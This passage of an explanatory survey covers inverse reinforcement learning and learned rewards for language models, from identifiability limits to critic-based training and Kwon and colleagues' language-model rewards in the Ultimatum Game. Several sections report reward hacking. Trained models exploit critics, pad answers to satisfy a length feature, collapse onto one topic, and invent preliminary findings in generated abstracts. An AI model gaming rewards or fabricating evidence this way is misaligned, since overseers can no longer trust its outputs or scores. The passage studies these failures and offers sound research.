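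The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by combining laws with starting conditions, but they could instead treat the whole history of the universe as a starting condition and have laws that do nothing. If simplicity can't exclude a degenerate split of behaviour, perhaps it can't exclude that one either, yet few people would give up on finding the laws of nature. But someone who only wants to predict events, or chess moves, can use any split that predicts them correctly. A machine that will maximise the reward needs the right split, and a human brain may have no single part that corresponds to a reward function.

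None of these objections affects the third step. Even if the true pair is the simplest of all, its negation is nearly as simple.

### How much depends on the programming language

The length of a program depends on the language, so the result holds only for "reasonable" languages. For example, one could design a language in which the program for the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair needs an enormous program. Switching between two languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open question.

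Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting a pair into its negation, or into one of the degenerate pairs, never adds more than c to its length. The first three steps follow almost immediately from this definition, so the argument depends heavily on it. The definition describes ordinary programming languages well, since finding the action with the highest reward takes a loop and a comparison, and negating a reward takes a minus sign.

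But a small difference in simplicity can make a large difference in probability. Occam's razor is often applied by halving a hypothesis's probability for every additional bit of length. If the negated pair were just 10 bits longer than the true one, the true pair would be about 1,000 times as probable. In another equally ordinary language, the negated pair could be 10 bits shorter, and the odds would be reversed. The player's moves can't determine which language to use. A language with short words for common human aims and errors would probably favour the true pair, but choosing that language means building in knowledge about people that the preference for simplicity was supposed to replace.

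Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than a program that produces the behaviour directly. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a planner that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

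### What observers have to assume

People infer each other's aims all the time, and they often agree. Anyone who saw the chess player wince at each lost piece would conclude that the player wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Because their theorems apply to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation.

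Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumption" for a claim about the reward function or the planner that observed behaviour can't establish, such as which aims are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Two examples are that people who enter chess tournaments usually want to win, and that people wince when something has gone wrong for them. The theorems show that a designer has to give the learner some assumptions of this kind, not that preferences are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set will be enough. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can, by itself, establish how they ought to be.

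Every IRL method already contains such an assumption. Ng and Russell assumed that demonstrators are optimal, and Ziebart and colleagues assumed that demonstrators make worse choices less often. Economists face the same problem, as Rawat and Rust describe, but they usually explain inconsistent choices by assuming that people choose optimally and respond to circumstances the researcher can't see. Each of these assumptions can fail when someone repeatedly makes the same mistake. For example, a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit will look like a person who wants to smoke.

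*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reviews several attempts to build more realistic planners. Evans and colleagues modelled people who discount the future hyperbolically, which means they give disproportionate weight to rewards that are close. Such a person can sincerely plan to quit smoking tomorrow, then smoke when tomorrow comes. Singh and colleagues modelled people who dislike risk. Chan and colleagues tested a range of biases and found that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of writing it by hand, but ran into significant practical difficulties.

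Other kinds of evidence can also help. An observer can ask the player for an explanation or look at how the player reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the second option with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely pair of cards would give Bob a better hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which she might do for either of two reasons. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that she will lose.

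If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. The observer would need to know what the program's variables stand for. With a human Alice, the observer would need to know what patterns in her brain activity stand for, which is much harder. It would be easier to watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. But to take that hand as proof of what she wants, the observer must already assume a good deal about how people pursue their aims.

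### How wrong can the assumed planner be?

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters how much error a learner can tolerate. Assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate work this out for the three standard models: the optimal model, the Boltzmann model (the action-based noise model from the taxi study) and the causal entropy model.

| Assumed planner | Errors that still leave the optimal policies right | Errors that still leave the ranking of all policies right |
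|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | The ranking can't be recovered even without errors |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong noise level only |
| Causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model is the most robust to wrong assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves. Suppose a driver uses the best of three routes on 60% of days, the second best on 10% and the worst on 30%. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will correctly infer which route is best, but it will rank the worst route above the second best. If the best route closes, it will therefore choose the worst one.

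The condition in the table is still demanding, because the best action has to be the most frequent one in every state. It allows for random slips but not consistent mistakes. A weak chess player's most frequent move in a difficult position is often bad, so the guarantee doesn't cover the losing player.

Under all three models, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead the learner to infer rewards that have the wrong optimal policies. In the three-state town, a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 may infer the shaped rewards, since they also make going straight the best choice. If the driver's actual discount factor is 0.5, the detour is worth 18 − 0.5 × 10 = 13 under those rewards, against 10 for going straight. The learner would then recommend the detour to a driver for whom it is really worth only half as much as the direct road. Skalse and Abate found this sensitivity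 surprising, since researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But their standard is strict, because it requires exactly the same optimal policies. They expect that a small error in the discount factor would usually do little harm, but leave the question open.

### Demonstrators who fall short or are still learning

Two papers from May 2026 weaken the assumption that the demonstrator is near-optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several people who share an aim but are good at different parts of the task. The designer states a limit on how far short of optimal each person might fall. The learner then keeps only the reward functions under which everyone's shortfall is within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

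Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew one shortcut and ignored the other 19. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under that function. With one demonstrator, this shortfall was 0.389 for the new method and 0.564 for maximum entropy IRL. With 20 demonstrators, each knowing a different shortcut, it was 0.043 and 0.550. Maximum entropy IRL gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignored any given shortcut. The new method requires only that no demonstrator be too far from optimal, so one person who takes a shortcut can show its value.

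The same pattern appeared with a small language model that learned to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of the five demonstrators could use one calculation tool correctly and got the other four wrong. With demonstrations from all five, the new method scored a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

The stated limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If nobody knows how far short a demonstrator falls, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose limit and tightening it while checking the results, which requires some independent way to recognise good results. Many reward functions can satisfy all the limits, so the learner picks one that favours the demonstrators as much as possible over a baseline policy, which the designer has to assume is much worse. The method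 would fail if the losing chess player were the only demonstrator, because a tight limit excludes the wish to win, which the player falls far short of fulfilling, while a loose limit admits both the wish to win and the wish to lose.

If the player is a beginner who will improve, the order of the games is evidence. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn, such as a film service whose customer is still finding out which genres they like. The observer sees the person's choices but not how much they enjoyed them. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns.

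The demonstrator may be a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall per choice shrinks towards zero. If each choice is worth between 0 and 1, an observer who always guesses that the person's best option is whatever they chose last will lose at most 1 point more in total than the person does. But the observer can't learn how the person values the other options. For example, a customer who watches a thriller every night may love thrillers and get nothing from anything else, or may like all genres equally. Both kinds of customer have no regrets and behave identically, so any estimate of their preferences must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

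Someone who still occasionally chooses worse options, and chooses them less often the worse they are, reveals more about their preferences. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this person as a Boltzmann chooser whose estimates of the options converge on their true values. The observer can then infer the full set of preferences, up to an arbitrary constant, from how often the person chooses each option, and the average error shrinks over time. The observer needs to know how noisy the person's choices are, and learns more slowly when the person hardly ever chooses some of the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the limits on human reasoning.

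Both models of learning assume that people get better at achieving what they want. On that assumption, a chess player who begins to win after a year of practice probably wanted to win all along, and the early losses were mistakes. The assumption doesn't help us infer what a player wants if the player never improves.

A learner that only copies behaviour can reproduce the player's moves without inferring whether the player wants to win. But it will also reproduce the player's mistakes, and so lose the games that the player would lose.

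## Can demonstrations supply rewards for training language models?

Developers of language models face the same choice between copying behaviour and inferring a reward from it. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In MDP terms, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. A demonstration is a prompt and a good answer, which may be written by a person or a stronger model.

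### Fine-tuning copies one token at a time

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on such demonstrations, is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the United States and the demonstrated answer is "Washington, DC". If the model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.5 and the rest of the answer a probability of 0.9 after "Washington", the whole answer has probability 0.45 and the loss is −ln 0.45, or about 0.8.

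Zeng and colleagues explain that minimising this loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrators' distribution of answers and the model's. The divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer in the data, so fine-tuning pushes the model to give some probability to everything the demonstrators wrote. If 5% of their answers are careless, a perfectly fine-tuned model will give careless answers 5% of the time.

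In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstrated answer suggests apologising, explaining the delay and giving a new deadline. Many other replies would be just as good. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the demonstrated wording by taking probability away from all the others, whether they are polite or rude.

### A reward inside the fine-tuned model

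Even so, fine-tuning is also a form of IRL, as Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove. They start from the equations of causal entropy IRL, in which log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding a token has a certain outcome, so without discounting Q(s, a) is the reward for the token plus the value of the longer text s′. Substituting this gives

log π(a|s) = R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Over a whole answer, all the V terms except the first cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The log-probability of an answer is therefore its total reward minus V(s₀), and V(s₀) is the logarithm of the sum Z from maximum entropy IRL. Fine-tuning maximizes the probability of the demonstrated answers, so it also finds a reward function under which they are as probable as possible.

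Li and colleagues state the result for inverse soft-Q learning, a version of IRL that searches for Q instead of R. They assume that answers have a maximum length, that a finished answer has no further value, that γ is 1, and that the learner adds no penalty to keep the rewards small or simple.

The fine-tuned model's log-probabilities can therefore serve as a reward for every token, but they contain no extra information about what the demonstrators wanted. Like the function f in AIRL before Fu and colleagues split it, this reward favours whatever the demonstrators did. Maximising it with the same allowance for randomness would reproduce the fine-tuned model.

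Maximising the total without that allowance is worse, because a log-probability is never positive. If every token has a probability of 0.8, each one lowers the total by 0.22. An answer of 10 tokens then scores −2.2 and an answer of 100 tokens scores −22, so the learner can score higher by ending its answers early.

To remove this bias, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability a half-trained copy of the model assigns to the same token. If a token's probability rose from 0.4 to 0.8 in the second half of fine-tuning, its reward is ln 2, or about 0.69; if it fell from 0.4 to 0.2, its reward is about −0.69. Reinforcement learning on this reward in effect pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it.

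Li and colleagues tried this on four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using 100,000 demonstrations. With GPT-4o as the judge, the new models won 55% to 67% of comparisons with their fine-tuned versions on three sets of prompts. Without the subtraction, they won only 40% to 51%. These win rates are better evidence for the method than the theory is. Li and colleagues prove that a gain in the substitute reward implies a gain in the true one, but only if it exceeds twice the answer's length times the largest error on any token. For an answer of 500 tokens, if the largest error is 0.01, the proof can't confirm any gain below 10 points.

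### Answers that no program can check

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to prefer good answers, however they are worded, if something can score them. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis have no such checker, because the criteria are hard to specify and acceptable answers vary widely. People can compare pairs of answers instead, but collecting their choices is slow and expensive.

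A good chain of reasoning is even harder to score or copy. Demonstrations often contain only the final answer, and many chains of reasoning could lead to it. Fine-tuning a model that reasons before it answers would require summing the probability of the demonstrated answer over every possible chain, which is infeasible.

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses a contest like GAIL's instead. A critic is given a demonstrated answer and one of the model's own answers to the same question, and must identify the demonstration. The model gets a reward when the critic chooses wrongly. A single language model both writes the answers and acts as the critic, and it reasons before responding in each role.

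The critic can also declare a tie. Without this option, it would have to guess between two equally good answers, which would make the model's reward noisy. In the best settings for the smallest model on maths problems, the critic received a reward of 1 for a correct choice, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong choice, so it maximised its expected reward by declaring a tie unless it was more than 55% sure of its choice. The model received 0.6 for a tie.

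Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks:

- In Countdown, the model has to combine four whole numbers to make 24. A model with 1.5 billion parameters got 54.4% right after RARO, compared with 40.7% after fine-tuning and 57.7% after reinforcement learning with a checker.
- On DeepMath, a set of harder maths problems, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 57.5% with RARO and 66.2% with a checker. Fine-tuning left it at 42.3%, slightly below the 44.2% it had scored before any training.
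- In poetry, which has no checker, GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poem to the expert's 25.0% of the time after RARO and 5.9% of the time after fine-tuning.

RARO recovers most of the benefit of a checker in Countdown and a little over half of it on DeepMath, but it needs more training than a checker does because the critic has to learn first. In poetry, the rewards and validation scores fluctuated during training, though the validation scores improved overall.

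The model also learned to exploit the critic. It cycled through a fixed set of tricks, and the critic stopped recognising the old ones as it learned the new ones. Cai and colleagues therefore drew half of the critic's training examples from a store of the model's past answers. The smallest model scored 41.3% on DeepMath with the store and 35.4% without it, about the same as the 35.7% it reached with fine-tuning.

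### Scoring the steps of an argument

When demonstrations include the reasoning, a critic can learn to score individual steps. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to do this and calls the method R-AIRL. A critic trained only to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own text might learn to recognise writing style rather than good reasoning. R-AIRL therefore labels the model's reasoning as good if it reaches the same final answer as the demonstration and bad if it reaches a different one. The researchers also insert errors into demonstrations and use these as bad examples.

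When a problem has only one right answer, agreeing with the demonstration is nearly the same as being correct. The labels then provide much of the information an external checker would, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as not needing one.

The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after fine-tuning and after R-AIRL. Fanconi and colleagues tried three versions of R-AIRL, scoring only the end of the reasoning, every 15th token, or every token, and the table shows the best result in each case.

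| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Medicine (MedReason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 85.8 | 48.1 → 50.6 | 65.4 → 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 → 80.6 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 79.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 → 90.4 | 53.9 → 55.6 | 67.4 → 69.2 |

R-AIRL did better in seven of the nine cases, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap in four of those seven. Picking the best of three versions by test score also favours it. The clear gains are all in school maths, the only one of the three subjects with demonstrations written by people. Plain fine-tuning did about as well or better in the other two.

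Scoring every token gives the most detailed feedback but was the least stable in training. In school maths, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% with this version. On the mixed subjects, the learned reward could keep rising without any lasting gain in accuracy, which is reward hacking. Fanconi and colleagues attribute these problems to the critic's errors in scoring individual tokens, which make the reward noisy.

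A learned reward can also be used to choose among finished answers. When Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 settings. The model that had fallen to 38.4% gained the most, 17.4 points, but still scored well below the fine-tuned model.

The detailed rewards were more useful for finding errors. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in correct solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. When a critic built on Llama3.1-8B scored every token, the sharpest drop was within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance.

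### A reward made of eight named features

It is hard to tell what a neural critic is rewarding. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, returned to features that people choose and name, as Abbeel and Ng did for driving. Their method, PARED, describes each answer with eight numbers:

- Helpfulness and harmlessness, each scored from 1 to 10 by another language model, Gemma 3 27B.
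- The shares of the answer that belong to each of five topics, which a standard statistical method finds from the words in the answers.
- The length of the answer in tokens.

A discriminator then estimates the probability D that an answer is a demonstration. It is a logistic model, which converts a weighted sum of terms to a probability. The 44 terms are the eight features, their squares and the product of each pair. The reward is log D, so an answer with D = 0.5 gets −0.69 and one with D = 0.9 gets −0.11. As the language model changes, the discriminator trains again on that model's recent answers.

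This is close to feature matching. Wiliński and colleagues show that the discriminator can do no better than chance if and only if the model and the demonstrations have the same average for every term.

For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations by answering 2,000 prompts twice, once for an adult and once for a child. A single model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to answer both audiences, with a separate discriminator for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and Wiliński and colleagues counted a win only if it chose the same answer both times. They left ties out of the win rates. They repeated the experiment with a second model, Gemma 3 4B.

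| Training | Win rate, Qwen2.5-3B | Win rate, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 50.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 72.1% | 51.7% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to favour one answer over another without a separate reward function. Here the demonstrations were the favoured answers, and Qwen2.5-3B generated the others.

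The Qwen results support learning the reward. Maximising the two scores directly made the fine-tuned model worse, while a reward that also accounted for how the demonstrations combined the features improved it. With Gemma, however, maximising the scores beat PARED by 14 points, so whether the demonstrations add anything to the scores seems to depend on the model.

It is also unclear whether PARED improved Qwen by making it imitate the demonstrations better. After fine-tuning, the model's features were already close to those of the demonstrations. Training with PARED increased the distance between them from 0.0075 to 0.0236, on the measure Wiliński and colleagues used, while the win rate rose. They acknowledge that some of the gain may reflect the judge's preferences in style or length.

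With only 500 demonstrations, training on the learned reward did better than fine-tuning, regardless of the starting model. Fine-tuning alone won 57.9% of comparisons, PARED alone won 64.6%, and the two together won 65.5%.

### How the length feature became a loophole

Wiliński and colleagues also tested training the discriminator once, fixing its weights, and continuing to train the fine-tuned Qwen model on the resulting reward. The weights on length were positive, at 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, so longer answers tended to receive higher rewards.

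The model's average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored a randomly chosen answer from the model as more like a demonstration than a randomly chosen demonstration about 92% of the time. But the model's win rate was only 58.1%, far below the 79.0% for fine-tuning alone.

When the discriminator kept learning, answers averaged about 648 tokens at the end of training and the win rate was 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, giving a win rate of 83.7% even with a fixed discriminator. Because the features have names, the researchers could trace the problem to particular weights. This would be much harder with a neural critic, but it only works for loopholes that involve a named feature.

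One language model wrote the demonstrations, another scored two of the features and a third judged the results, so the experiment did not test learning from people, despite the paper's title. People did choose the features, and the reward can depend only on those features. Honesty, for example, can affect the reward only through its effect on helpfulness, harmlessness, topic or length, even if it matters to the user.

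### A judge larger than the model it trains

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (October 2026), Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues asked whether a better judge could close the gap between learned rewards and those from a checker. Their judge is a separate language model that can be much larger than the model it trains. It is given one answer at a time, without the reasoning behind it, and the reward is its estimate of the probability that the answer is one of the references.

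They tried this on multiplying four-digit numbers, on a version of Countdown in which the model writes code, and on working out a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure. For multiplication and chemical formulas, the table shows the percentage of correct answers. For Countdown, it shows the average score, where a solution earns 1 if it passes the test, 0.2 if it fails, and 0 if a program can't read it.

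| Task | Fine-tuning | Judge the same size as the model | Larger judge | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5% | 86.1% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Countdown in code (average score) | 0.449 | 0.718 | 0.878 | 0.858 |
| Chemical formulas | 94.5% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

With a larger judge, the learned reward matched or beat the checker in all three tasks. One likely reason is that the checker gives every wrong chemical formula the same reward, while the judge can give nearly correct formulas a higher one. But Bou and colleagues trained longer with the judge than with the checker. In Countdown, the judge's instructions also stated the rules for a valid solution, so the judge did not have to infer them from the references.

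Fine-tuning was by far the best method for chemical formulas, perhaps because explicit reasoning matters less there. It failed at multiplication, where the fine-tuned model had to give the product without working it out first.

Bou and colleagues also found that a fixed judge can be exploited even if it is a capable language model. They trained a model to write research abstracts, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed judge. They gave Haiku a real abstract alongside each generated one and told it that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept learning, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied.

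Their last experiment used real abstracts from grants funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The model had to write each abstract from the grant's title alone. People with a biomedical PhD, or studying for one, then read a real and a generated abstract and tried to pick out the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time, give or take 9 points, so they did no better than guessing. They were wrong 44% of the time on abstracts from the same model before this training, and 37% on those from GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three leading models. Five language models used as judges were wrong less often than people, about 35% of the time.

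This comes closer than PARED to a test of learning from people, but an abstract can pass for a real one without describing good research. As training went on, the model began to support its hypotheses with preliminary findings. It must have invented them, since it had only a title to work from, and the reward probably encouraged this because real abstracts contain such findings. A person could forbid invented findings in one sentence, but the judge can't learn that rule from the abstracts because their text doesn't show whether an experiment took place.

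## How did Kwon and colleagues get a reward from a few examples or a description?

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a language model to judge an agent's behaviour, so that a rule stated in one sentence can train the agent. The user writes a prompt that describes the behaviour they want or gives a few examples of it. The language model is then given a text account of what the agent did and outputs yes or no, depending on whether the behaviour matches the prompt. This output becomes the agent's reward.

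Many papers cite this work as Kwon et al. (2022), probably because it was submitted that year. ICLR, the machine learning conference that published it, had a full-paper deadline of 28 September 2022 and met from 1 to 5 May 2023. The experiments therefore date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What was wrong with the existing options?

Kwon and colleagues objected to both usual ways of telling an agent what to do. Writing a reward function is unintuitive, especially for a quality like versatility. Learning one from labelled data takes a large, expensive dataset. Either way, much of the work has to be repeated for each new user. In their example, a working mother who needs a living wage may want a stubborn agent to negotiate her salary, while a new employee who hopes to get on well with the company may want a versatile one.

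Language models are trained on a great deal of text about stubbornness, fairness and compromise, so Kwon and colleagues hoped that a few examples would be enough for a model to identify which of these a user meant. They relied on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. The standard way of training chatbots on human feedback instead fine-tunes a reward model on many human judgments. Abbeel and Ng had remarked that a goal can be easy to state in English but hard to write as a function. With Kwon and colleagues' method, the user only has to supply the English statement.

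The method is an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning. Its examples are labelled outcomes, some with explanations, and people can provide them without performing the task well. Unlike a demonstration, a labelled example can show bad behaviour and mark it as bad. If the losing chess player in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem sincerely labelled each loss "undesirable", we would know that the player was not trying to lose, which no number of recorded games could establish.

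Many reward functions can fit a few labels, and the language model narrows them down using what Kwon and colleagues call "commonsense priors about human behavior". These priors serve as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. The priors come from the model's training text, so the user cannot read them or easily change them.

### From a prompt to a policy update

The user writes their part of the prompt once, before training starts. Training then repeats these steps:

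1. The agent completes an episode, which is one run of the task.
2. A small program, the parser f, turns the episode into text.
3. Another program joins four pieces of text into a prompt: a description of the task (ρ₁), the user's examples or description (ρ₂), the account of the episode (ρ₃), and a question asking whether the episode meets the user's objective (ρ₄).
4. The language model answers the question.
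5. A second parser, g, looks for "Yes" or "No" in the answer and converts it to 1 or 0.
6. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with this number as the reward.

In symbols, the reward for an episode is

R = g(LLM(ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃ρ₄)), where ρ₃ = f(episode)

The result is a number, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. But it is crude, because a yes or no doesn't distinguish a slightly unfair deal from an outrageous one. The method also requires some engineering, since Kwon and colleagues wrote both parsers by hand for each task. The parser f determines what information the language model receives about an episode. If f leaves out something that matters to the user, changing the prompt can't recover it.

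Kwon and colleagues' accuracy figures come from one language model in 2022, text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They set its temperature to 0, so it chose the most probable next token each time instead of sampling. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut the model down on 4 January 2024, so nobody can now repeat the experiments exactly.

To test the method, Kwon and colleagues needed objectives with known right answers, so they wrote a reference definition for each one and hid it from the language model. They used these definitions to calculate two scores. Labelling accuracy is the share of the reward labels given during training that agree with the definition, and agent accuracy is the share of the trained agent's behaviour that satisfies it. They tried the method on two kinds of one-step game and on a longer negotiation task in which people also judged the agents.

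### When to turn down money

In the Ultimatum Game, a Proposer receives a sum of money and proposes how to split it with a Responder. If the Responder accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything.

According to the summary of experiments in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), human Proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, and their most common offer is half. Responders often refuse low offers, giving up money to punish the Proposer. A Responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a Proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing.

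Kwon and colleagues trained an agent to play the Responder for users with five different objectives:

- Refuse any offer below 30% of the money.
- Refuse any offer below 60%.
- Refuse an unfair offer if it is below $10, and otherwise accept it.
- Refuse an unfair offer if it is below $100, and otherwise accept it.
- Refuse anything other than an exactly even split.

They described each objective to the language model in two ways. One prompt had ten examples, each with a proposed split, the Responder's decision and a label for whether that decision was desirable. The other had a single example followed by a short explanation. They tested on 50 new, randomly generated proposals. To reduce the number of queries, they collected the language model's answers to these proposals in advance and used the stored answers as rewards.

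For comparison, they trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units on the same labelled examples. This supervised baseline had some advantages, because it received the splits as numbers instead of text and the researchers kept whichever version scored best on the test proposals. But it could not read the explanations.

With ten examples, the language model and the baseline did about equally well. Kwon and colleagues were not surprised, because the boundary between offers to accept and offers to refuse is simple enough to learn from ten examples. Both were perfect on the even-split objective, which is trivial because a random split is almost never exactly even, so refusing is almost always right.

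With one example and an explanation, the language model stayed accurate while the baseline, trained on the same example, got much worse. When the researchers removed the explanation, the language model's labelling accuracy fell by 31.67 percentage points on average and agent accuracy by 28.8 points.

### What the explanation gave away

Kwon and colleagues print one of these prompts in full, for the user who refuses anything under 30%. Reworded, it goes like this:

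> Two people are dividing $10. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts or refuses it. If the second refuses, both get nothing. A good outcome is one in which the second person punishes the first for being selfish. In one game, the first person proposed keeping $9.78 and giving $0.22, and the second refused. Was this a good outcome? $0.22 is less than $3, so refusing was right and the outcome was good. In another game, the first person proposed keeping $9.21 and giving $0.79, and the second refused. Was this a good outcome? Work it through.

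The first paragraph describes the task, the second gives the user's example with its explanation, and the third contains the new episode and the question.

The explanation in the prompt contains the user's threshold, since $3 is 30% of $10, although Kwon and colleagues stress that they do not explicitly mention the user's true objective. The language model has to work out that the same figure applies to the next offer and then compare 79 cents with $3. This requires using the language of the explanation, which the baseline could not do, but it doesn't require inferring the user's threshold from a single case.

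Without the explanation, this example would give the same prompt for a user with a threshold of 30% and a user with a threshold of 60%, since both would approve of refusing 22 cents. The language model would then give the same labels for both users, so it would label every offer between 30% and 60% wrongly for one of them. If offers are spread evenly, that is 30% of all offers.

The results weaken the case for using the method in the Ultimatum Game. Kwon and colleagues motivate the experiment with a user who can't name the exact percentage they would be happy with (32.4%, say) but can point to splits they like. Such a user can label ten splits, and with that many labels the language model had no clear advantage over a tiny neural network. It had an advantage when the explanation named a figure. However, a user who can name the figure can write the reward function in one line of code.

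Ten labels in this game also contain no more information than ten demonstrations. There are only two possible actions, so labelling a refusal as undesirable is equivalent to demonstrating acceptance. The baseline is therefore very close to behavioural cloning. Labelled outcomes should have more of an advantage over demonstrations in tasks with many ways to go wrong, such as negotiation. Kwon and colleagues did not compare their method with IRL on any task.

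Kwon and colleagues tested whether the prompt needed the task description. Removing it raised labelling accuracy by 8% on average when the prompt had one explained example, but lowered accuracy by 4.4% when the prompt had ten examples. They concluded that removing it had no clear effect. The game is famous, so GPT-3 may have recognised it from the examples, although it hardly needed the rules because it only had to compare an offer with $3.

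If a user leaves out the threshold and lets the model decide what counts as a reasonable split, Araujo and Uhlig's results suggest that the choice of model would matter a lot. They asked six language models to play the Proposer, or to advise a person who was playing, with between $10 and $10,000 at stake. The average offer ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 67.9% for a small Llama model. The wording also mattered. They estimate that a larger Llama model offered about 92% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20% when it advised a person. Making an offer is different from judging one, so these results don't show how the same models would label outcomes, but they are a good reason to tell the model the threshold.

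### Objectives that already have a name

Some objectives are so well known that a user may not need to give examples. Kwon and colleagues tested this zero-shot case, in which the prompt contains no examples, on four classic two-player games. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating gives the best outcome, but only if both players do it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events.

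Each player has two possible actions, so each game has four possible outcomes. The user wants outcomes with one of these properties:

- **Total welfare:** the two rewards add up to the largest possible sum.
- **Equality:** both players get the same reward.
- **Rawlsian fairness**, after the philosopher John Rawls: the player who gets less gets as much as possible.
- **Pareto-optimality:** no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

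The table applies them to Chicken, with the rewards that Kwon and colleagues used.

| Outcome | Rewards | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 2 and 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only player 1 swerves | 1 and 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Only player 2 swerves | 3 and 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Neither swerves | 0 and 0 | No | Yes | No | No |

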